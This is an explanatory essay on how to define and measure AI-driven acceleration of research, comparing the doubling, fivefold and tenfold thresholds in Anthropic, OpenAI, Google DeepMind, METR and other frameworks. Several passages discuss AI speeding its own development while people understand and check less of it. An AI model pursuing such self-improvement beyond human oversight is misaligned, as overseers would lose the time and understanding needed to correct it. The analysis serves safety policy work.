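# Has AI doubled the pace of research? Thresholds for research acceleration and the evidence that would show them

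## What it means to speed up research

Research acceleration is a rise in the speed at which a science or technology improves. The cause now under discussion is artificial intelligence (AI), which writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for scientists, including those who build the next AI systems. AI companies, forecasters and governments have named thresholds at which this help would call for special attention, usually a doubling of the pace of research and sometimes a tripling or a tenfold increase. Judging whether a field has reached such a threshold is hard because people use "twice as fast" to mean at least five different things, and a laboratory can be twice as fast in one sense and hardly faster in another in the same year.

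Faster science is the main benefit people hope for from AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, notes that predictions about automated AI research often include an end to most cancers and a century of technological progress within a decade, but also human extinction. The fear centres on AI that speeds up its own development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert workshop that as AI did more of the research, people would understand and check less of it, and would have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Each improvement might also speed up the next. Safety work might not keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure than capability, and that institutions adapt at their own pace. Leaders of AI companies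 have signed a joint statement with a similar warning, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reproduces.

### One laboratory, one year

In January, a hypothetical laboratory that develops AI models gives every researcher an AI coding assistant. Its staff and its stock of chips for experiments stay the same all year. Before January, each researcher spent four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and four on other work, such as reading, planning and arguing about results. The assistant halves the time each coding task takes, so the staff now finish those tasks twice as fast.

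Over the whole day the gain is smaller. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of a third. If the researcher still spends half the day on code, the day yields twice as much code and the same amount of everything else, which would have taken twelve hours without the assistant. That looks like a gain of half. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, works through an example with the same numbers and shows that the gain in the value of the work lies between these two figures, as long as people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. Where it falls between them depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. In METR's illustrative formula, value is the square root of the product of code and everything else, which gives a gain of about 41%.

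That factor is the *researcher uplift*, or how much AI raises what a researcher produces in the same working time with other resources unchanged. In April the laboratory gets a better assistant, which makes coding, half of the researchers' tasks, four times as fast as it was before January. By the same formula, researcher uplift reaches 2, meaning researchers are twice as productive as they were before January.

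Real workers report the same kind of gap between speed and value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate of the gain from AI was a factor of 3 for speed and a factor of 1.4 to 2 for the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. METR is somewhat sceptical of these self-reports, but one would expect speed to rise more than value if people shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up.

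"Twice as productive" can mean different things. It can mean that a company would be equally happy without AI if all its employees worked twice as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a model from the AI company Anthropic, prefers this meaning. It can also mean that the AI is as useful as doubling the number of employees, with the new ones of the same quality. Doubling the headcount is worth much less than doubling everybody's speed, so the two meanings give different numbers for the same assistant.

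In July the laboratory runs two hundred experiments a month, up from one hundred. It has the same chips, so the average experiment gets half the computing power. Many of the new experiments are also ones that nobody would have bothered to run when code took longer to write. METR's staff call such work "Cadillac tasks", and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives examples from work at METR, including redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Counting papers has the same weakness as counting experiments.

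Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa estimates that the increase would correspond to a researcher uplift of about 2.8, if the new code is as good as the old, and to research and development going about 1.8 times as fast. Colleagues at METR disagree with some of Kwa's assumptions, but the estimates show how much growth in code output can overstate the speed-up in research.

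Much of the loss at the last step comes from limited computing power. A researcher who can write code instantly still has to wait for the experiment to run and then work out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagine an AI that speeds up coding about a hundredfold and guess that it would make the search for better AI methods only five times as fast. The Redwood essay estimates that staff working at four times their normal speed would make research about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The second figure is lower because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The constants in both estimates are rough personal guesses. In the invented laboratory, a researcher uplift of 2 is assumed to make the search for better methods about 1.4 times as fast.

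### Effective compute

By December the laboratory has a new model and needs a measure of results to tell how much progress it made that year. The *pace of progress* is how much such a measure improves in a year. For AI models, a common measure is *effective compute*.

Effective compute expresses every improvement as if it were extra computing power, or compute. METR (2025) defines the gain between two models as how many times as much compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using methods from the older model's time, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. Suppose a laboratory trained last year's model with 3 times the compute of the model before it, and had also found algorithms that needed only a third of the compute for the same result. With the old algorithms, it would have needed 3 × 3 = 9 times the compute, so effective compute grew ninefold.

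"Algorithms" here covers everything except raw computing power, and Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data. The multiplication is also a simplification, because some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested in small models explained less than a factor of ten. They also found that a modern transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. So a company that buys more compute can appear to have found better algorithms.

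In the autumn, the laboratory's investors paid for a training run with 18 times the compute of the year before. Its algorithms were also 4.5 times better, so effective compute grew by a factor of 18 × 4.5 = 81.

### Two years of progress in one

This kind of progress compounds, so an 81-fold improvement is exactly twice as fast as a 9-fold improvement over the same period, even though it is nine times as large. At the slower pace, an 81-fold improvement would take two periods, with a 9-fold improvement in each.

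A laboratory that starts at 1 and gains a factor of 9 every year reaches 9 after one year, 81 after two and 729 after three. Its pace is constant when measured in logarithms, even though the yearly differences (8, 72 and 648) grow ninefold each year. A logarithm counts how many times one has to multiply by a fixed number to reach a value. If that number is 3, then 9 is two triplings and 81 is four, so the laboratory gains two triplings a year. To double its pace, it has to gain four triplings in one year, a factor of 81, which would otherwise take two years.

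Making two years of progress in one therefore means squaring the yearly factor, and making three years of progress in one means cubing it. Doubling the factor from 9 to 18 would give 2.63 triplings a year instead of 2, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

The rule applies to anything that grows by multiplication. One example is the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The yearly multiple roughly tripled although the pace only doubled, because doubling the pace squares the multiple, and 3.3 squared is about 11.

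On some scales, a doubled pace means twice the yearly gain, with no squaring. One example is a *capability index*, which combines many standard tests into a single score to compare models from different years. When progress is steady, the index rises by a similar number of points each year.

### Faster than before, or faster than without AI

The laboratory's measured progress has doubled under the squaring rule. The *acceleration factor* is this year's pace divided by a baseline pace, so it is 2 when the baseline is the previous year. But most of the change came from the investors' money. Suppose the laboratory would have spent the same money on the same training run without AI, and improved its algorithms threefold, as it did the year before.

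| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Triplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | ×3 | ×3 | ×9 | 2 |
| This year | ×18 | ×4.5 | ×81 | 4 |
| This year without AI | ×18 | ×3 | ×54 | 3.63 |

The acceleration factor is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 relative to the past rate. It is 4 ÷ 3.63, or about 1.1, relative to the progress the laboratory would have made without AI, the *no-AI counterfactual*. AI made the laboratory's researchers twice as productive, and the laboratory's progress doubled from its past rate, but that progress was only about 10% greater than it would have been without AI.

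The opposite can happen when problems get harder. Suppose that in the following year the easy improvements to algorithms have run out, so that without AI the staff would find only half a tripling, a factor of 1.7. The AI tools have also improved and now double the speed of that work, so the staff find one full tripling. Algorithmic progress is then exactly as fast as it was before AI, but twice as fast as it would have been that year without it. Somebody who only compared this year with the last year before AI would see no change and might conclude that AI was doing nothing.

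An identity connects the two baselines. Acceleration against the past equals the effect of AI multiplied by the effect of everything else that has changed, which is the no-AI pace now divided by the past pace. In the first year that is 1.10 × 1.82 = 2, and in the second, for algorithms, 2 × 0.5 = 1. *Attribution*, or deciding how much of an acceleration AI caused, consists of estimating the second factor, which need not equal 1. METR observed in 2025 that just maintaining the rate of AI progress already took potentially unsustainable growth in investment.

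Evidence that AI capabilities are improving faster does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up the trend whether or not AI helped anyone invent it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data later in 2026 and addressed the two questions separately. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it judged separately that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold.

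A past rate of research can be observed, but the answer depends on which years one picks, and recent years already include some help from AI, which makes later acceleration look smaller. The counterfactual rate, without AI, can't be observed. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the speedup factor at 5 if one week of work on algorithms with AI achieves as much as five weeks would without it. By "without AI" they mean only without systems from after 2024, whereas *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses the systems publicly available in January 2023 as its baseline. A reader of that essay objected that developers of reasoning models use other AI models to generate training data and grade answers, and that the whole method might fail without them. If so, early models had already sped up research enormously by this definition, although nobody would describe those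 years that way. The essay's author replied by limiting the definition to work that employees would otherwise do, and admitted that this made it less precise.

The right baseline depends on the concern. Legislators who need time to respond to new capabilities need to compare the current pace with the past pace, because faster progress leaves them less time whatever its cause. Someone worried that AI will speed up its own improvement needs the comparison with progress without AI, because an acceleration caused by more investment would not continue without that investment.

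## The published thresholds, from a doubling to a factor of ten

A complete threshold for research acceleration specifies what has to speed up, by what factor, compared with which baseline, for how long, and whether AI has to be the cause. Most published thresholds omit at least one of these. Their factors range from 2 to more than 10, but they apply to different things, such as effective compute, the time between two AI models, biology, or the productivity of American science. A threshold with a larger factor is therefore not always harder to meet. For example, if investors could triple the pace of research by buying more chips, that might happen before a doubling that has to come from AI.

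### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has the most detailed of these thresholds and a long record of revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) separated two levels of automated AI research. The lower was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The higher was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". To meet that definition, the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The increase could be observed or projected.

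Anthropic estimated the old rate by multiplying three yearly factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The product is about 35, so two years of progress is 35 × 35 = 1,225, which the company rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. A doubled pace would mean about 550-fold growth in a year if that factor were 2, and about 2,200-fold if it were 4.

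Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline but no longer mentioned effective compute. The test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the baseline rate into one. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic accepted that it could mean either doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Researcher productivity is much easier to double. In the hypothetical laboratory, researchers who were twice as productive found better methods only about 1.4 times as fast.

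In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that a doubling refers to capabilities. It means as much progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" in one year as in two years at baseline, which Anthropic distinguished from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's changelog. The baseline changed from a past period in version 3.0 to the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.

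The company illustrated the new rule with the step from 9-fold to 81-fold growth in effective compute. The example shows the arithmetic and does not replace the estimate of 35-fold. Growth of 81-fold in a year is only 1.24 times as fast as 35-fold growth, so anyone who took 81-fold as the threshold could declare it crossed far too early.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It keeps two routes across the threshold that version 3.1 had introduced. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which now has these conditions:

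- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
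- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely. In April it had been enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

The standard of proof for the cause is low, requiring only a plausible link to automation. The pace requirement is stricter than "doubling" suggests, because it compares a developer's progress with its fastest sustained stretch in the past rather than its average. Suppose a developer averaged two triplings of effective compute a year before AI helped, but managed two and a half a year during its best three generations. It would need five triplings in a year, a factor of 243, to meet the requirement. Doubling the average pace would take only four, a factor of 81.

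Anthropic does not define a model generation, and three generations cover less time when a developer releases models more often. In 2025 Anthropic measured the world's most capable model, but the 2026 versions do not specify whose capabilities count. A developer allowed to count only its own models might double its pace by catching up with competitors.

Because of the word "expect", Anthropic can also declare the threshold met before any model has produced the acceleration. It did so in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, based on future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgment concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The two are easy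 to confuse because the policy defines the threshold mainly by the pace of progress but then uses it to classify individual models as "highly capable".

If a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must give a fuller version to at least one external reviewer, who publishes an assessment. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It does not promise to delay if its competitors are close behind and lack strong safety measures.

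### When AI only offsets a slowdown

In its second year, the hypothetical laboratory improved its algorithms twice as fast as it would have without AI, but no faster than before AI. Under the April wording, this counted as a doubling because the only baseline was the expected pace without AI, but it doesn't count under the July revision, version 3.4.

Let A be the factor by which AI multiplies this year's pace, and let N be the pace expected without AI, divided by the fastest sustained pace of the past. The current pace is then A × N times that past pace. Version 3.1 required A to be at least 2, and version 3.4 also requires A × N to be at least 2.

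If investment has pushed N above 1, the first condition is harder to meet. The hypothetical laboratory was in this position in its first year. Its pace doubled, but A was only 1.1, so it would fail under either version. If research has become harder and N is below 1, the second condition is harder to meet. In the laboratory's second year, N was 0.5 for algorithms, so under the July rule AI would have had to quadruple the pace instead of doubling it.

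SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes a short version of the rule from Anthropic's August risk report. This version refers only to a doubling beyond "pre-AI-acceleration rates", so someone who relied on it could easily miss that there are two baselines.

Anthropic says it makes the exclusion because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. If AI has only kept the pace of progress steady, there may be a strong argument that the pace will stay steady, because the forces that slow research could keep cancelling out AI's contribution.

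The weakness of this argument is that the two forces need not stay in balance. Suppose that without AI a laboratory's pace would fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.4 over three years, while AI multiplies it by 1, then 2, then 5. The actual pace is 1, 1 and 2. In the second year AI is responsible for half of all progress, but the pace has not reached the threshold. A year later, the pace has doubled. In another laboratory, the pace without AI might fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 while AI multiplies it by 1, 2 and 4, so the actual pace stays at 1. The measured pace would be identical in both laboratories for the first two years. To tell them apart, one would need to know how fast AI's contribution was growing and how fast research was getting harder.

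Anthropic can partly avoid this problem because an expected doubling counts. If its staff foresaw the jump in the third year, they could declare the threshold met in the second, though this protection depends on how accurate their forecast is.

The reason for a slowdown matters too. A slowdown will probably last if the easy discoveries have run out, but a shortage of chips may end within a year. If AI has been doubling the pace during such a shortage, then once the shortage ends, progress could be twice as fast as it was before the shortage, even if AI doesn't improve further.

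The danger that people will understand and check less of the research doesn't depend on its pace. Anthropic's other criterion is met only when models could replace the entire research staff. A company whose models did four fifths of the research at the old pace would meet neither that criterion nor the one for pace.

The exclusion therefore makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it leaves growing dependence on AI uncovered. A separate, lower threshold on A alone would cover it. Anthropic notes that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. Until such a threshold exists, evaluators can tell readers more by reporting the ratios of the current pace to both the past pace and the pace without AI than by reporting only whether the July rule's threshold has been met.

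In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the new wording on automated research harder to parse but fine. But he argues that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher, especially when an event that would trigger them is approaching, because they are supposed to bind a company in advance. The July revision did make the threshold harder to cross, since every acceleration that satisfies version 3.4 also satisfies version 3.1, but not the reverse. The revision may have delayed Anthropic's declaration but did not prevent it.

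### OpenAI's fivefold and Google DeepMind's "substantially"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, tracks AI self-improvement as one of its risks because it could make AI harder for people to control. The framework sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical.

A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold is defined by researcher uplift and sets no multiplier for the pace of progress.

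A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does the work of a research scientist better than any human. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a full generation of improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which would have taken about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

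*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a factor of five is too permissive when Anthropic uses two. It also objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance and doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months". Most of this seems right. The vagueness of "several months" matters because research continues at five times the 2024 pace while everybody waits to see whether the acceleration lasts. If "several months" means three, 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace will have happened before the indicator is met, and if it means six, 30 months will have. The leading indicator is supposed to give earlier warning, but it requires a superhuman researcher, and a company might greatly speed up its research with less capable models.

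The essay proposes that OpenAI should stop when METR's time horizon for its models, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. This would be easier to check than the size of a generation. But a time horizon measures a model's capability and can't by itself show whether research has become faster. If long horizons do lead to faster research, this threshold would serve as an early warning.

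The wording of the fivefold rule above comes from the 2025 framework, which may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company was still applying it in August, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that same month that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, and a rewrite could change the fivefold rule.

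Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version describes a level at which people have used a model to accelerate AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. At another level, a model can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level follows the same logic as Anthropic's early versions, with a historical baseline and AI as the cause. But "substantially" could mean 1.5 or 3 times as fast, and "historical rates" could mean the average of the past decade or of the past two years. With terms this vague, an outsider would have trouble showing that Google DeepMind had crossed the line, and so would the company if it wanted to show that it hadn't.

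### A threefold acceleration, whatever the cause

Forecasters need a question that someone can settle later, so they tend to specify more details. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked a small group of AI experts and experienced forecasters about a threefold acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as effective compute growing at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. At three times the earlier pace, a year's worth of progress would take four months.

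These are the same years as in Anthropic's 2025 rule, so we can use Anthropic's estimate to gauge the size of the event. Growth of 35-fold a year for six years multiplies effective compute by about 1.8 billion. Fitting that into two years would require about 43,000-fold growth each year, compared with about 1,000-fold in a single year for Anthropic's doubling.

Unlike the companies, the forecasters did not make AI's contribution part of this definition, so a vast increase in spending on chips would count even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. The event is therefore easier to recognise, since nobody has to work out what would have happened without AI, but it is weaker evidence of self-improvement. The difference may matter less in practice, because the forecasters thought a much faster build-up of physical compute unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements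 after the main training run.

The event is hard to measure because effective compute requires a judgment that two models built with different methods perform equally well, and no single benchmark can compare models that are years apart in ability. METR therefore proposes a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to estimate the models' relative economic value. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the definition differently, and its own informal description uses another baseline. It describes the event as making three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, in every single year. If AI improved faster in those years than between 2018 and 2024, tripling that pace is a harder test than the formal question sets.

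### Ten times faster, and a doubling by government

Claims about a tenfold acceleration usually concern science or technology as a whole. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to judge an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude" (ten times) faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. This differs from predicting that the acceleration will happen, because someone can accept the argument and doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research. The five years are the time within which the acceleration would arrive. AI Impacts didn't specify how long it would last or how to measure technological progress.

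Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific prediction for biology and medicine in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that after very powerful AI arrives, the field could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in the next 50 to 100. Matching the ends of the two ranges gives a factor of 10, though the ranges alone would allow anything from 5 to 20. The baseline is a future without AI, so if human biologists were going to slow down because their problems were getting harder, AI that made up for this would count towards Amodei's factor, as it would have under Anthropic's April rule. Nobody could confirm the exact factor, because nobody can observe those 50 to 100 years of biology without AI.

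In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discuss a century of technological progress in a decade. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The acceleration factor averages 10 over the decade but could be much higher at the end. If the pace started at the normal rate and rose steadily, it would have to reach 19 times that rate by the tenth year to average 10. An observer who checked after two years would find a factor below 5 and might wrongly conclude that the prediction was failing.

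The US government has the more modest aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This is the Department of Energy's goal for the Genesis Mission, its programme to build AI systems for science with the data and supercomputers of the national laboratories. President Donald Trump launched the programme by executive order in November 2025.

If productivity means progress per dollar or per scientist, doubling it doubles the pace of research only if the country keeps spending as much and employing as many scientists as before. With half the budget, progress would continue at its old speed. "Impact" might refer to citations, patents, products or economic growth, which can move in different directions. The government wants to reach its goal, so it has a reason to choose flattering measures, while a company that must adopt costly safeguards when it crosses a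 safety threshold has a reason to choose measures that rise slowly.

### The thresholds side by side

| Source and date | What speeds up | Factor | Baseline | Period | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | 2 | Average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 | One year, observed or projected | A model is able to cause it |
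| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress | 2 | Pace from 2018 to 2024 | One year | A model could bring it about |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | 2 | Expected pace without significant AI help | One year, observed or expected | Plausibly a substantial cause; more acceleration could follow |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | 2 | Expected pace without significant AI help, and fastest past pace without it over at least three generations | One year, observed or expected | Plausibly a substantial cause; more acceleration seems likely |
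| OpenAI, High, 2025 | Work of its researchers | As much as one skilled assistant each | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | The model has this effect |
| OpenAI, Critical, 2025 | Progress equal to one model generation | 5 | Time needed in 2024 | Several months | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated | People have used the model to accelerate development |
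| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Effective compute | 3 | Pace from 2018 to 2024 | Two years, before 2029 | None required |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Technological progress | More than 10 | Not stated | Arrives in less than five years | AI does nearly all research and development |
| Amodei, 2024 | Biology and medicine | About 10 | What human biologists would achieve without AI | 5 to 10 years | AI causes it |
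| Forethought, 2025 | Technological progress | 10 | A century of progress, such as 1925 to 2025 | Ten years | AI drives it |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Productivity and impact of American research | 2 | Not stated; presumably the level at launch | Within ten years | AI is the means |

A doubling can mean very different amounts of progress. If the Genesis Mission succeeds, and the productivity of American science rises steadily to twice its current level over ten years, it will grow by about 7% a year. With the same resources, the country will make about 14 years of progress at today's pace in that decade. If the pace doubled at once and stayed there, as it would in a field that kept meeting Anthropic's test, the decade would contain 20 years of progress. Forethought's threshold is 100 years of progress in a decade.

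Meeting a higher threshold for AI development doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones either. A developer that tripled its pace purely by buying chips could satisfy the forecasters' definition without crossing Anthropic's threshold. If AI raised the pace to 2.5 times the best past rate and further acceleration seemed likely, that would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not satisfy the forecasters' definition. And a company could reach OpenAI's Critical level as soon as it finished training a superhuman research agent, before the agent had sped up anything.

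Even Anthropic's detailed rule does not specify which scale to use for measuring aggregate capabilities. Two evaluators could apply the same clause to the same models and disagree about whether the pace had doubled, because one counted points on a capability index and the other estimated effective compute.

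## Choosing a measure of progress in AI development

Evaluators mostly measure AI progress in one of four ways: effective compute, capability indices, time horizons and log-perplexity. Whether the pace appears to have doubled can depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, nearly double the earlier rate. Progress on METR's time horizon sped up by only 40% that year, in October.

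### Effective compute

When effective compute is the measure of progress, doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor. To estimate the growth between two models, an evaluator can plot test scores against compute for several models of different sizes built with the older methods, then extend the line until it reaches the newer model's score.

This works only if the models share a test that is neither too hard for the old ones nor too easy for the new one. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, shows how quickly models can approach the maximum score on a test. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1, on a test where guessing would give 25%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If one model scores near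 the bottom of this range and another near the top, the scores show which is better but give little idea how much compute separates them.

Models in between can bridge the gap. If the second model represents 9 times the effective compute of the first, and the third represents 9 times that of the second, the third represents 81 times that of the first. The errors multiply too. If each estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5, a chain of six estimates is too high by a factor of about 11. Comparing two periods reduces the problem, because the same bias inflates both. A true doubling of the pace, from 9-fold to 81-fold growth a year, would appear as a change from 13.5-fold to 121.5-fold, which is an acceleration factor of 1.84 instead of 2.

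Sometimes no model built with older methods scores as high as the new one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5, a larger model without training in reasoning, scores 137. To estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match o1, an evaluator would have to extend the trend line past GPT-4.5 and assume that it stayed straight.

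A developer who wanted a high figure could also run the old methods with poor settings, or pick the test on which the new methods do best. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since they seldom know how much compute a developer used. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Anyone who had multiplied those estimates by a separate figure for better algorithms would have overestimated effective compute.

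### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the need for one test that suits every model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a statistical technique that can also compare pupils who sat different exams. The technique gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. A common form of the equation for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

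score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model X gets 50% on the easier one, model Y gets 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one, and model Z gets 88% on the harder one. In the equation, 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 88% means that it is 2 units higher. Y is therefore 2 units above X, and Z is 2 units above Y. This puts Z 4 units above X, even if Z was never tested on the easier benchmark. With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores, so it doesn't matter much if scores are missing for many combinations of model and benchmark.

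Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, 2.3 times as fast as the 6 points a year among models that don't reason.

Those points need not represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter. The ECI can't supply one, because its scale can be changed without affecting its predictions. If we replaced every C with e^C and every D with e^D, and rewrote the equation to suit, it would predict exactly the same scores. But X, Y and Z would move from 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The step from Y to Z, which equaled the step from X to Y on the original scale, would now be more than seven times as large. No benchmark result can show which scale is right, because both fit the results equally well.

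So even if the index is rising twice as fast, concluding that AI is improving twice as fast requires assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. An evaluator can partly test that assumption by checking whether the index keeps a steady relation to a measure that is meaningful on its own, such as the length of the tasks that models can finish.

What an index measures also depends on its mix of benchmarks. If most of the tests that still challenge the best models are about mathematics, the top of the scale mainly measures mathematics. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says the ECI combines 37 benchmarks. Todd guesses that mathematics counts for more at its upper end, while Anthropic's version, the AECI, contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works independently. According to the reference page *Epoch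 AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

Todd's essay shows how easily this causes confusion. On the AECI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have made six months of progress in two. An outside estimate on Epoch AI's scale put the model on the existing trend. A reader pointed out that this estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, made to compare the model with those from OpenAI and Google. The two results did not come from independent tests, so neither could confirm or refute the other.

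Developers can raise an index by training models on tasks that resemble its benchmarks. If the index is private, they can also choose the benchmarks, and outsiders can't rerun them. Even if developers don't try to inflate it, an index leaves out work that nobody has turned into a test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, when it reviewed Anthropic's data, warned that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

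### Time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is expressed in time, a unit that people outside the field can understand. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated each model's horizon from the results. No existing test covered a wide enough range, so METR combined three. The tasks range from 66 fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

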